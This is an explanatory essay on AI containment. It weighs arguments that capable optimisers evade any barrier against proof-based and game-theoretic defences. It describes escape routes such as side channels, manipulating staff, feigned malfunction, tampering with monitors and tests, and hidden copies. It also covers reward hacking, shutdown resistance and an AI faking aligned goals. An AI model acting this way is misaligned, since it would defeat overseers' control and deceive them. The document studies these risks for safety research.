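# Whether robust, hard-to-exploit systems can contain highly capable optimising agents

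## Containment and what makes a system hard to exploit

AI containment means keeping an AI system's effects within limits set by its operators, whatever the system is trying to do. It is also called boxing or confinement, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats the three words as synonyms. Operators contain a system with barriers such as a sandbox (a restricted computing environment for running untrusted code), a rule that blocks network traffic, a filter on the system's output, or a person who has to approve each action. Most of the tools come from computer security and a few from game theory. Researchers in both fields have long studied whether a defender can build a system in which a capable opponent finds nothing worth exploiting.

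### Optimisers and exploits

An optimiser is a system that searches among possible actions for those that score highest on some criterion. AI safety researchers often use a narrower definition from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which requires the system to search internally and represent its objective explicitly. A planning program is an optimiser under both definitions, while a bottle cap is only the product of one, its designer. Learning algorithms are also optimisers, since training a neural network is a search through its possible parameters. An exploit can therefore arise during training, when the search settles on parameters that happen to use a weakness, or later, when the trained agent searches for a way to do its task.

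An agent exploits a system when it uses a weakness in the system to get a result the designers meant to prevent. It can do this without malice or awareness. For example, a program that ranks plans only by score will put a plan that relies on a bug at the top if that plan scores highest. Highly capable optimisers are harder to contain than ordinary software because they search through more plans, including some the designers never considered.

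### Average case and worst case

A system can be reliable on average and still be easy to exploit. Suppose a garden fence has 500 boards and one of them is loose. If children kick balls against it at random, 499 in 500 will bounce back, so its average-case reliability is 99.8%. A dog that wants to get out will test the boards one by one and find the loose one in an afternoon. Worst-case robustness requires good behaviour on every allowed input, including those an opponent picks, so a single loose board is enough for the fence to fail that standard.

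Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts "Murphy's computer", which has to work despite random faults, with "Satan's computer", which has to work while an intelligent adversary tries to make it fail at the worst possible moment. He takes the phrase "Satan's computer" from Anderson and Roger Needham.

Random testing is unlikely to reveal failures that occur only on rare inputs. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of showing a failure. They also define a worst-case measure for classifiers, which finds the change within a permitted size that most increases the classifier's error on each ordinary input, then averages the resulting errors over many inputs. Finding the worst change for each input is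 usually intractable, so evaluators approximate it with the best attacks they have. If those attacks are weak, the evaluation can overstate the classifier's robustness.

The phrase "within a permitted size" is part of a threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker can do, know and access. The owner of a fence, for example, might assume that the dog will push but not dig. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside the stated assumptions does not refute the defence, though it may show that the defence has little practical use. This rule is fair for comparing research papers but less reassuring for containment, because an agent may act in ways the threat model excludes.

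They consider it good practice to assume an adaptive adversary, one who knows how the defence works and tailors the attack to it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) applies the same standard to AI systems that learn to predict their surroundings: a test of one fixed disturbance against one fixed defence cannot support a claim about attackers who keep refining their attacks, and resistance to random corruption is not evidence of resistance to an adversary.

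### Exploitability

Game theory can measure a strategy's worst-case robustness. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the value of the game is the average result a player can guarantee against the best possible opponent. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines the exploitability of a fixed strategy as how much a best-responding adversary wins beyond its game value. If v* is the value, π is the strategy and b(π) is the opponent's best reply to it, the exploitability of π is v* − v(π, b(π)), the guaranteed result minus the result against that reply.

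Rock-paper-scissors is a small example. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) gives the game a value of 0. The table compares the average results per round of two players. One plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The other plays each move a third of the time.

| Opponent always plays | Player who favours rock | Uniform player |
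|---|---|---|
| Rock | ½·0 + ¼·1 + ¼·(−1) = 0 | 0 |
| Paper | ½·(−1) + ¼·0 + ¼·1 = −0.25 | 0 |
| Scissors | ½·1 + ¼·(−1) + ¼·0 = +0.25 | 0 |

The best reply to the player who favours rock is always to play paper, which wins an average of 0.25 points a round. Mixing moves can't do better, because it earns a weighted average of the payoffs from each move. The rock-heavy strategy's exploitability is therefore 0.25. The uniform player's exploitability is zero, because every move, and so every mixture of moves, earns an average of zero against it. This holds even if the opponent is cleverer or has more computing power.

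The player who favours rock also averages exactly zero against an opponent who picks moves at random, because the gains and losses in the three rows cancel. A tester who used only random opponents would rate the two players equally safe.

The uniform player's guarantee depends on the choices being really random and on the opponent not seeing them in advance. An opponent who could see the player's dice through a camera would win, even though the mathematics would still be correct.

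Playing safely can also mean winning less. Against someone who always plays rock, the uniform player still averages zero points, while a player who always plays paper wins a point every round. But the player who always plays paper loses a point every round to anyone who switches to scissors. *StratFormer* (2026) describes the same trade-off in poker, where equilibrium play protects against every opponent but wins less than it could against weak ones.

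In large games nobody can compute exactly how exploitable an agent is, because finding the best reply to it means going through the entire tree of possible play. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, call this barely feasible for one form of two-player poker with about 10¹⁴ decision points, and out of reach for Go, with about 10¹⁷⁰. They instead train a second agent to beat the first, which is held fixed, and take its winnings as an estimate. In Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker, they tried this on an agent that they had trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent lost 0.72 points a game to a program designed to approach equilibrium play, less than a third of what it lost to the exact best reply. The best reply won about 2.4 points a game (4.78 summed over the two seats), slightly more than the best reply to a player who moved at random.

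Exploitability doesn't measure how hard an exploit is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with a single losing line and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable, though the first is plainly the better player. They suggest looking at how much training an opponent needs to find the losing line. "Hard to exploit" can thus mean that no exploit exists, as with the uniform player, or that exploits exist but take a lot of training to find. Much of the disagreement over containment is about which of these a real system can achieve, and how long exploits would stay hard to find as optimisers improve.

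### What can be hardened

Hardening means removing weaknesses from a system or reducing what an attacker can reach. Operators could harden at least four things around an AI agent, and these differ in how precisely anyone can define "no weakness".

Most discussion of containment starts with the computer that encloses the agent: the operating system, the virtual machine, the network and the hardware. Defenders have an advantage here because engineers can often write down exactly what a program must never do. This makes formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification, at least possible, but the amount of code makes it difficult. Advanced AI runs on graphics processors. *The AGI Containment Problem*, a set of talk slides from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, quotes a former Nvidia developer who estimated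 in 2015 that the driver for such a chip had one to two million lines of code, plus another million for each programming interface it supports. Babcock and colleagues searched public vulnerability records and found that every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they examined had a critical vulnerability from the previous two years.

An agent can also exploit the way it is scored without attacking the computer it runs on. Designers can seldom measure what they want directly, so a grader (a program, model or person) scores the agent on a proxy, a measurable criterion that stands in for what they want. If a programming agent is scored on whether all tests pass, it may score as well by weakening the tests as by repairing the program. Researchers use the term reward hacking for scoring well on the proxy without doing the intended task. Even a flawless sandbox does not remove this weakness,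 because it comes from the difference between the proxy and what the designers want. The two kinds of exploit overlap in practice, though. MIRI lists scoring well on tests among the things that AI systems with many different goals would pursue, and that a flaw in their computing environment could help them do.

Neural networks that judge or filter the agent are a third target. Nobody has a complete written specification of "harmful text" or "good answer", so there is usually no standard against which to prove the network correct. Defences had a poor record up to 2019. Carlini and colleagues report that attackers could often reduce the accuracy of image classifiers from better than human to the level of random guessing, and that other researchers quickly broke most published defences. They call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, and can only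 gather evidence for this by trying hard to find one.

The people who read the agent's output or control access to it are another possible weakness. Babcock and colleagues see an advantage for the defender here, because only a few people need to deal with the system directly and an operator can screen and train them. But those few may face very clever deception. A message could also reach someone untrained, who might take a harmless-looking step, such as plugging in a device, without knowing what it does.

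Hardening one part of a containment system achieves little if the agent can attack a weaker part instead. If the agent has to get through several layers, however, it needs to find a weakness in each. Babcock and colleagues therefore recommend placing several dissimilar mechanisms one behind another, with alarms that let the operators shut the system down after a failed attempt.

### From confinement to AI containment

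In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure that it did not pass the data to the program's owner. Unlike wrong answers, a leak usually leaves no evidence. Lampson divided the possible routes for a leak into storage that an outsider can later read, legitimate channels such as the bill for the service, and covert channels, which are not meant for communication, such as the program's effect on the machine's load. A signal sent through the load may be slow and noisy, but coding methods can make it reliable as long as the program has any effect on the load.

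An unintended path for information, such as timing, power use or shared hardware, is now usually called a side channel. Shmatikov explains in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* that the information in a timing channel lies in when something happens rather than in what happens. Yampolskiy's essay *The AI containment problem* gives the example of an AI that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan.

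Lampson's first remedy was total isolation, in which the confined program calls on no other program. He rejected it as "quite impractical", since even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. He proposed instead that the customer fix in advance everything an outsider could observe, and that the operating system enforce this, slowing the program down if necessary. Where that took too many resources, the customer could accept some leakage and cap its rate. He thought a trustworthy operating system was possible, but doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to list every channel in even a moderately complex system. His case for the remedy covered only the leaks he had been able to think of, and an optimiser that searches more widely than its designers could find others.

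In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), a response to the philosopher David Chalmers, Yampolskiy extended the problem to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. He defined an "AI confinement problem" and proposed a protocol for a more secure environment, claiming only that this might delay harm. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy then drew on practical computer security in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) and, at more length, in their 2017 guidelines. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs most cognitive tasks about as well as people.) Besides leaking information, the agent in these papers might also falsify its own tests, tamper with the monitoring or leave copies of itself in hardware. Unplugging the network therefore prevents some escapes but does not protect the tests or the machine.

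The guidelines also grade containment by how much burden researchers will tolerate. Light containment, such as ordinary sandboxes and firewalls, has to be convenient. Medium containment adds a modest burden. Heavy containment requires strong theoretical reasons to believe that nothing can bypass it, and might limit a system to a handful of yes-or-no answers. Babcock and colleagues expected researchers in a competitive race to refuse heavy containment because it would make them fall behind.

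### Three answers

Some writers hold that no barrier will contain a capable enough optimiser, because whenever one route is blocked it will take the next best one (the "nearest unblocked strategy"). *On Controllability of AI* (2020) says researchers generally believe confinement will fail. Others hold that barriers can work, either because a proof rules out every exploit under a stated threat model, just as no opponent can exploit perfect play in a solved game, or because finding the remaining exploits takes more resources than the agent has. A third group would change the agent so that it does not look for weaknesses and, like Babcock and colleagues, would reserve containment for the period when people are still testing whether the change has worked.

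## The case that a strong enough optimiser gets around any barrier

The fullest case against relying on barriers comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who made it on the explanatory website Arbital. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, make similar arguments. All three are discussing superintelligent AI.

Bostrom wrote on the Oxford University Press blog (2014) that "where there is a superintelligent will, there can most likely be found a way". An AI with no means of acting on the physical world might manipulate people into acting for it. In his TED talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, he argues that the usual barriers could fail. A sandbox may contain a bug, and human hackers find bugs all the time. An AI disconnected from the network could still manipulate staff, just as hackers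 already talk employees into handing over their account details. It might also send radio signals with its own circuits, or pretend to malfunction so that programmers open it up and read something that manipulates them. Bostrom concludes that a superintelligence will get out sooner or later, so it has to be safe even after it escapes.

An engineer could try to block each route on Bostrom's list. The case against barriers depends on the claim that nobody can complete the list.

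### One flaw is enough

Arbital's *AI safety mindset* compares building a bridge with designing a cipher. A bridge engineer has to find a design that stands up, while a cryptographer has to find one that defeats every attack. If d is a design and a is any attack that the opponent is able to think of, the two tasks are:

- Bridge: find a d such that d stands.
- Cipher: find a d such that, for every a, a fails against d.

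The attacker needs only one attack that works. Suppose a system has 100 places where an attack might succeed, and each has a 99% chance of being secure, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 are secure is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If a stronger attacker can think of 500 such places in the same system, the chance that all are secure falls below 1%. Real weaknesses are not independent, and engineers can sometimes remove a whole class of them at once, but the example shows why a wider search favours the attacker.

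The failure of every attack so far is some evidence, but not proof, that the next will fail too. The evidence is weaker when the next attacker is more capable than the testers, because the testers tried only the attacks that occurred to them. Arbital quotes Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, about a cipher he devised at college and thought no intelligence agency could break. Years later he found the same scheme in introductory textbooks, as a homework exercise in code-breaking.

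Adding complexity to a system can also make it less secure. In 1926 the German Enigma machine gained a reflector, which sent each letter back through the wheels to scramble it a second time. The reflector also prevented any letter from being encrypted as itself, a flaw that codebreakers exploited. An extra layer around an AI could likewise introduce a new weakness, although the reflector was part of a single cipher, so it is weaker evidence about the separate, independent barriers that Babcock and colleagues recommend.

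None of this rules out a secure design. A rock-paper-scissors player who picks each move at random with equal probability meets the cipher standard exactly, because no opponent can expect to gain anything against them. The case against barriers also depends on the claim that real containment systems have weaknesses their designers can't see.

### The password machine

Arbital supports that claim with a dialogue between a cryptographer and the builder of a machine that performs a dangerous action only when someone enters the right password. The machine replies "Yep" to the right password and "Nope" to a wrong one, and the builder has proved mathematically that the program can't give any other reply or perform the action without the password. The builder has also checked the chip's transistors under a microscope and put the machine in a fortress with its own generator. The password is 20 random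 characters, and the machine's only link to the outside is a network cable.

Both proofs are correct, but the password leaks through the timing of the replies. The program compares a guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that starts with the right character. An attacker who can measure the delay can work out the first character, then the second, and so on.

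Suppose the password is 20 characters long and uses only the 26 letters of the alphabet. Guessing the whole password could take up to 26²⁰ attempts, or about 2 × 10²⁸. An attacker who works letter by letter needs to test at most 26 letters in each position, or 26 × 20 = 520 in total. Network delays add noise, so the attacker has to repeat each test many times and average the results. Even with a million repeats of each test, the total would be at most 520 million attempts. Guessing the whole password could take about 4 × 10¹⁹ times as many.

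The builder's proof covered only the contents of the replies. To show that the password would stay secret, the builder needed to prove the stronger claim that nothing an outsider can observe depends on the password unless someone has already entered it.

This example also offers defenders some comfort. Researchers demonstrated a timing attack on encrypted web servers in 2003, but security engineers know how to prevent such attacks. The cryptographer in the dialogue recommends making every rejection take the same time and limiting the rate of guesses. Once defenders know about a channel, they can account for it in their proofs.

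Arbital mentions that a computer's pattern of memory access can produce signals on mobile-phone frequencies. Operators can block those signals with a metal enclosure, but Yudkowsky expects there to be another channel, which they may not have thought of.

He distinguishes security that stops your little brother from reading your files, security that stops a major government, and security that stops a superintelligence from getting what it wants. He says that computer security can, with great effort, force a government to send someone to break into your house instead. He calls security against a superintelligence "unobtainable", and adds that people who somehow achieved it would have trouble knowing that they had. The nearest thing to an exception, though he isn't sure of it, is a machine that only reports whether statements follow from the standard axioms of set theory, and that can send out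 just 20 bits at controlled times.

### Options the defender cannot list

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. On the board, a strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice, because a novice who could predict its every move could play just as well by making those moves. The same program is easy to contain off the board, because the novice knows it won't reach out and knock over the pieces.

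How much a stronger mind can do therefore depends on the domain. *Rich domain*, a short definition from the same project, calls a domain rich if its possibilities are too many and too irregular for people to search for all the best strategies, and its known rules don't let them easily set absolute limits on what can happen. Tic-tac-toe on paper is not rich, since even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. But a machine that plays tic-tac-toe is a physical object in a much richer world. *Real is rich* lists ways to win an actual game of chess, such as bribing the opponent with candy, drugging the opponent, or moving the pieces when nobody is looking.

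A defender might not recognise a winning strategy even after seeing it. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of a person from the 10th century who wants to cool a house, and who might think of diverting a stream through the living room but wouldn't think of an air conditioner. Even with an exact drawing of one, this person wouldn't see that it cools air, because they don't know how pressure relates to temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor. If an AI had a comparable advantage over its operators, they could read its escape plan and approve it without recognising what it was.

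One objection is that even a highly intelligent agent doesn't know everything. Because people know the rules of chemistry very precisely, *Strong uncontainability* accepts that no agent, however clever, could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemistry. *Real is rich* notes that a pebble thrown on Earth pulls on the Moon, but accepts that an AI couldn't use this effect. A physical channel may therefore be useless to an agent trying to escape. The agent may also lack facts that it can't deduce, such as what software encloses it.

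The air conditioner is also a loose comparison, because people learned to build one through centuries of experiments, while a contained agent has few chances to experiment outside its box. Yudkowsky's side can answer that people in earlier centuries were also overconfident in their understanding of nature.

These pages give more modest probabilities than the word "unobtainable" suggests. *Real is rich* puts the chance that a superintelligence is uncontainable at one in three or more, unless its options are as limited as those of the set-theory machine. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether the best achievable confidence in a sandbox with no rich output channel is nearer 20% or 80%. For someone who expects an escape to be catastrophic, a one-in-three chance is enough reason not to rely on the barrier.

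Yampolskiy makes a stronger claim. He counts the unpredictability of AI, which he also calls cognitive uncontainability, among the impossibility results of AI safety. (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) make a separate argument, using a theorem about what a computer can decide.) But a defender doesn't always need to predict what an agent will do. The chess novice, for example, can't foresee the program's next move but can be sure it will stay on the board.

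### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a hypothetical AI with the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps with chores. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points from any plan in which the AI administers heroin, so it switches to cocaine. They ban every known drug, and it plans research into a new one. After further bans, it considers paying people to administer the drugs, then running an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. After one more ban, it goes back to its chores and all seems well. By the time it thinks of altering people's brains directly, it is too capable for the programmers to edit against its will.

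Suppose the AI scores heroin at 90, cocaine at 88 and jokes at 10. The penalty lowers heroin to −10, so cocaine becomes the highest-scoring plan, though it is no better for people. The programmers have lowered the score of one plan without changing the criterion that made it attractive.

The organisers of a naval war game had a similar experience in the early 1980s with Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. Eurisko designed a fleet in which damaged warships swapped places with ships held back as fuel tenders. The rules allowed this, but players had used it only in desperation. The organisers made the swap slower from 1982. By Lenat's account, the new rules created more loopholes than they closed. In one, a damaged ship sank itself so that it wouldn't make the fleet less agile.

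Arbital expects the pattern under three conditions:

- The agent searches by consequences, so if designers block one route to a goal, it may find a similar route to the same goal.
- The domain is rich, so nobody can be sure of having described every plan that is close to the forbidden one.
- The agent has no exact specification of what people want in that domain.

Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet the second condition, because designers who forbid the centre square can go through the entire game and confirm that no other square has the same effect. Chess is too large for people to check this way, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its designers don't have to keep patching it. In richer domains, Arbital recommends listing the plans an agent may use instead of those it may not, so that any new plan is forbidden until someone approves it.

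In the happiness story, the penalties are part of the AI's own scoring. An external barrier affects the AI's search in much the same way, because it closes a route without changing the goal. But one barrier can close many routes at once, as unplugging a network cable does, so operators may not have to block each route separately.

A learning agent might also generalise from its patches. After bans on heroin, cocaine and marijuana, it could infer that people don't want it to drug anyone. According to Arbital, a set of examples labelled by people probably wouldn't cover everything they care about. The single word "poisonous", for instance, describes a very complicated set of molecules. The agent might learn the wrong lesson, such as how to keep its supervisors from objecting. Whether an agent generalises well enough from patches depends on how it learns, and the happiness story can't answer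 that question because its AI learns nothing from them.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented on the page that maximising a goal while ruling out bad solutions with improvised penalties "looks totally doomed", and so thought that nobody sensible would build such a system. If designers can't define what they want, he argued, they need an AI that doesn't maximise an explicitly defined goal. Yudkowsky suggested that their real disagreement was over whether advanced agents would search a rich space of options for the highest-scoring one. He thought they would, including the "approval agents" that Christiano favoured, which choose actions that their overseers would approve of.

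### The omni test

Yudkowsky concludes that the first line of defence should be an agent that doesn't want to get out. In Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, designers consider what an AI would do if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome. If it would do something catastrophic, they should treat that as a bug, even if the AI will never have such powers. Similarly, NASA engineers who found that a rocket would explode whenever four planets lined up would fix the code without checking when the next alignment was due.

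The omni test is meant to find where safety depends on a guess about what an AI can't know or do. Using it doesn't require believing that an AI will become omniscient. Suppose programmers plan to watch for sudden gains in capability and press a pause button if they see one. They are assuming that no gain will be too fast for them. An AI designed to pass the test would detect the gain itself and pause until they approved.

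Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* applies this thinking to escape. Operators who box an AI that is trying to reach the internet are running a search for escape routes and hoping it finds none. Even if it finds none, they have used computing power on a search they didn't want. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, similarly advises against running an AI that would resist being shut down, even if its operators are convinced that the resistance would fail.

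Yudkowsky still wants barriers as a fallback. He compares them to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, which engineers build even though they don't plan for the core to melt down. He thinks an escape attempt should surprise the operators and lead them to look for the assumption that was wrong.

When Yudkowsky and Soares wrote, nobody knew how to build an agent like this. An AI that searches for ways to fetch coffee will, if it is clever enough, also search for ways to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee while it is off. Soares wanted a shutdown button that operators could always use, that the AI had no reason to press or to stop others from pressing, and that the AI would help keep in working order. He knew of no design with all three properties. Changing the agent could therefore fail too, so the weakness of barriers doesn't by itself show that changing the agent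 is safer.

Christiano questioned how much the omni test should require, asking whether every part of a system with many parts has to be safe if just one of them becomes omniscient. He thought this would be a nice property but an ambitious one, and he didn't expect large gaps in power to develop unnoticed in normal operation. Yudkowsky replied that the system should detect when one part gets too far ahead and then limit it or shut down, and asked what would keep the AI safe otherwise. Another commenter pointed out that Christiano had only said the situation was unlikely. The dispute is about both how low the probability is and whether a low probability is good enough.

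In his comments on *AI safety mindset*, Christiano also observed that a safety method can fail because a clever opponent might break it or because it makes AI a hundred times as expensive to run. Time spent on one problem leaves less for the other. He preferred to find workable methods first and become more cautious later, and guessed that a similar strategy would have suited the early days of cryptography.

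Christiano accepted some of the comparison with computer security. He agreed that designers should assume a maximiser will maximise very well. AIXI, a mathematical design for an agent that maximises a reward signal, is an example. Its designer, Marcus Hutter, imagined people controlling the signal, but his student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing control of it. Christiano found it much more speculative to assume that any impressive training run might produce a malicious superintelligence with some other goal, and saw little resemblance between that problem and computer security.

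The reply on the page was that evolution had already done something similar. It selected humans for passing on their genes, and humans ended up caring about other things. A capable AI with the wrong goal might also pretend to have the right one. Designers who had fixed every difference they knew of would then be like programmers who had fixed every known security hole but couldn't prove that none remained.

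### Which premises are empirical

The asymmetry between attack and defence follows from what each side has to do, but we can't infer from it how many working attacks remain in a particular system. There might be none in a small program with the right proof and a great many in an operating system. Researchers can investigate this by looking for flaws and recording whether they become harder to find.

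How rich a contained agent's options are is also partly an empirical question, because it depends on the hardware, the channels the operators leave open and whether the agent can talk to people. According to Arbital, it is "extremely likely" that any superhuman adversary able to show information to people could manipulate them. Experiments can measure how persuasive existing systems are, but they provide less evidence about far more capable systems.

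Developers can study whether trained systems search across many kinds of plan and choose between them by their consequences, and whether they look for a way round when someone blocks the first plan. They can also test how well patches generalise. These questions were mostly hypothetical when Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed them, but developers now have AI agents they can test.

The hardest premise to test is the size of the gap in ability between an AI and the people containing it. A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case for a general audience, lists whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity as one of three questions the book leaves open. If an agent is only slightly more capable than its testers, the attacks they have tried are a fair guide to the ones it will find. Yudkowsky envisions a gap more like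 that between a mouse and a human, and nobody can test a barrier against such an agent without first building the agent.

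## The case that barriers can hold

One version of the view that barriers can hold relies on proof. If a defender can prove that no attack works, the barrier doesn't need to be tested against a superintelligence, because the proof covers every opponent, including those nobody has built. In another version, defenders accept that some attacks would work and try to make them too hard for the agent or less rewarding than doing the task.

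### Limits that bind any opponent

*Checkers Is Solved* (2007), by Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues, reports that perfect play by both sides in checkers leads to a draw. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, and dozens of computers had worked on the problem almost continuously since 1989. The researchers could prove the result without examining every position, because a player who can always draw needs only one good reply to each move the opponent might make, at every turn until the game reaches a position whose result is already known. A player who follows these replies can't lose, however capable the opponent is.

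Poker players can't see each other's cards, so a safe strategy has to choose some moves at random, as in rock-paper-scissors. Michael Bowling and colleagues computed a nearly perfect strategy for one two-player version in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2015). The best possible opponent would win an average of 0.000986 big blinds a hand against it (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Even if that opponent played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, the resulting 61 million hands would be too few to show with 95% confidence that the strategy had any weakness. But a computer could play many more hands, so a weakness this small is harmless only if something limits how often an opponent can use it.

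A one-time pad can keep a message perfectly secret. The sender and receiver share a list of random numbers from 0 to 25, one for each letter. The sender moves each letter that many places along the alphabet, returning to A after Z. With the numbers 3, 10 and 20, YES becomes BOM. But RUN also becomes BOM with the numbers 10, 20 and 25, and every other three-letter message has its own set of numbers that turns it into BOM. All the sets are equally likely, so an eavesdropper who sees BOM learns only the length of the message. More intelligence wouldn't help, because BOM contains no other information about the message. The protection fails if the numbers aren't random, if the sender uses them twice, or if someone steals the list.

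A one-time pad has to be as long as the message, so most ciphers use a short key instead. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a trillion of them every second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. But there might be a quicker method than guessing. For some ciphers, cryptographers can prove that breaking the cipher is at least as hard as a well-known mathematical problem. Michael Rabin proved in 1979 that reading messages in his cipher without the key is as hard as finding the prime factors of a large number. Nobody has proved that finding the factors is hard for ordinary computers, and Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could do it quickly. People trust such ciphers because mathematicians have looked for a fast method for decades without success, but this is weaker evidence of security against an opponent who is a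 much better mathematician.

Solved checkers and the one-time pad show that even the cleverest opponent can't always find a way to win. But both guarantees apply to narrow settings with exact rules, and they don't cover an opponent who bribes the checkers player or steals the pad.

### Letting the AI write the proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose extending such guarantees to the computers that run AI and the dangerous equipment it might reach. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do anything provably impossible.

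Their plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a checker only has to go through one of them line by line. The checker for Metamath, a library of formal mathematics, is about 300 lines of code. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write a program and a proof that the program is safe, as long as they wrote the checker themselves. They would need to understand the checker and the specification, but not the proof.

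The procedure would be roughly as follows:

1. An AI, probably a neural network, learns a good method for doing a task.
2. People write a specification of what the program must and must not do, with AI helping them to spot omissions.
3. An AI rewrites the method as ordinary code and proves that the code meets the specification.
4. The hardware checks the proof and runs the code only if the proof is valid.

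Code that comes with such a proof is called proof-carrying code, an idea the computer scientist George Necula developed in the 1990s. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the finished programs will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. They think neural networks are powerful because they learn easily, and that once a network has found a good method, ordinary code can run it just as efficiently. Either the AI would write out its own method as code, or a second AI would extract the method by studying the trained network. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an AI able to turn all its knowledge into code might already have to be an AGI, which some researchers think would be too late.

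Tegmark and Omohundro also want physical barriers. If a terrorist group tried to use AI to make and release a deadly virus, design software would produce only molecules provably safe for people, data centres would run only certified programs, and DNA synthesisers and drones would not operate without a proof of safety. Chips could also depend on regularly receiving short-lived digital tokens, so that a regulator could shut down an AI by ceasing to issue them. To prevent tampering, a device might erase its cryptographic keys when its sensors detected an intrusion. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that an attacker with enough energy can probably destroy any hardware, and that self-destructing parts give attackers a way to disable equipment.

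Much of this didn't exist in 2023. People had verified a small operating-system kernel by hand, but it took "gargantuan effort", and the plan depends on AI doing such work quickly and at scale. As evidence that AI would soon do this, Tegmark and Omohundro cited the rise in the share of Metamath theorems it could prove without help, from 56.5% in 2020 to 82.6% in 2022.

They argue that only proof is enough. They infer from a theorem of Kurt Gödel's that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI might well find. The inference is reasonable for an exact property, since a computer has a finite number of states and someone could in principle check them all. But a flaw can exist and still be too hard to find. Someone who guesses a 128-bit key can read the messages, but guessing it would take far longer than the age of the universe. The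 theorem therefore doesn't rule out barriers that work by requiring too much computation to break.

Nobody can formally define "don't harm humans", but Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proofs of simpler specifications would already be very useful. One example, which they consider quite easy to write, is that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. However, the builder of Arbital's password machine had proved something very similar, and the password still leaked through the timing of the replies.

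### A model of the world outside

Most harm happens outside the computer, so a proof about a program's outputs isn't enough unless it also covers what those outputs would cause. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, therefore describe a family of methods with three parts:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
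- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

How much the world model has to include depends on the task. If an AI translates a program from one programming language to another, the specification might require the new program to do the same thing as the original and avoid certain security flaws. The world model then needs only the permitted inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. A self-driving car would need models of the roads, the weather and other drivers. It would also need monitors to check during the journey that the assumptions still held, and a backup system with a smaller set of safety rules in case they didn't.

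Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read and check. A strong guarantee requires at least level 8, where the verifier can report after a limited time how much of the system's possible behaviour it hasn't covered. Ordinary safety testing falls well below that level. They point out that OpenAI's testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of release.

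Theory has made other kinds of engineering much safer. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better understanding of structures later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% a decade. Bridge engineers don't face an adversary looking for mistakes in their calculations, though, so this is better evidence for the value of theory than for its strength against an adversary.

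People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that designers specify a set of things a person might do and require the guarantee to hold for all of them, without predicting which one the person will choose. A robot arm could be safe in this sense if it can't hit anyone, wherever they walk in the room. The chess novice in the previous section relied on similar reasoning. But if an AI can talk to people, the set may have to include everything they could be persuaded to do, and few useful systems would be safe for a set that broad.

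Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a guarantee can take account of errors in the model, in reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. If a proof covers n steps and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, the AI should meet the specification in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only about 37% if ε is one in a thousand. An optimiser makes ε harder to estimate, because a plan may score highly precisely where the model is wrong. An error rate measured in ordinary use could therefore be far too low.

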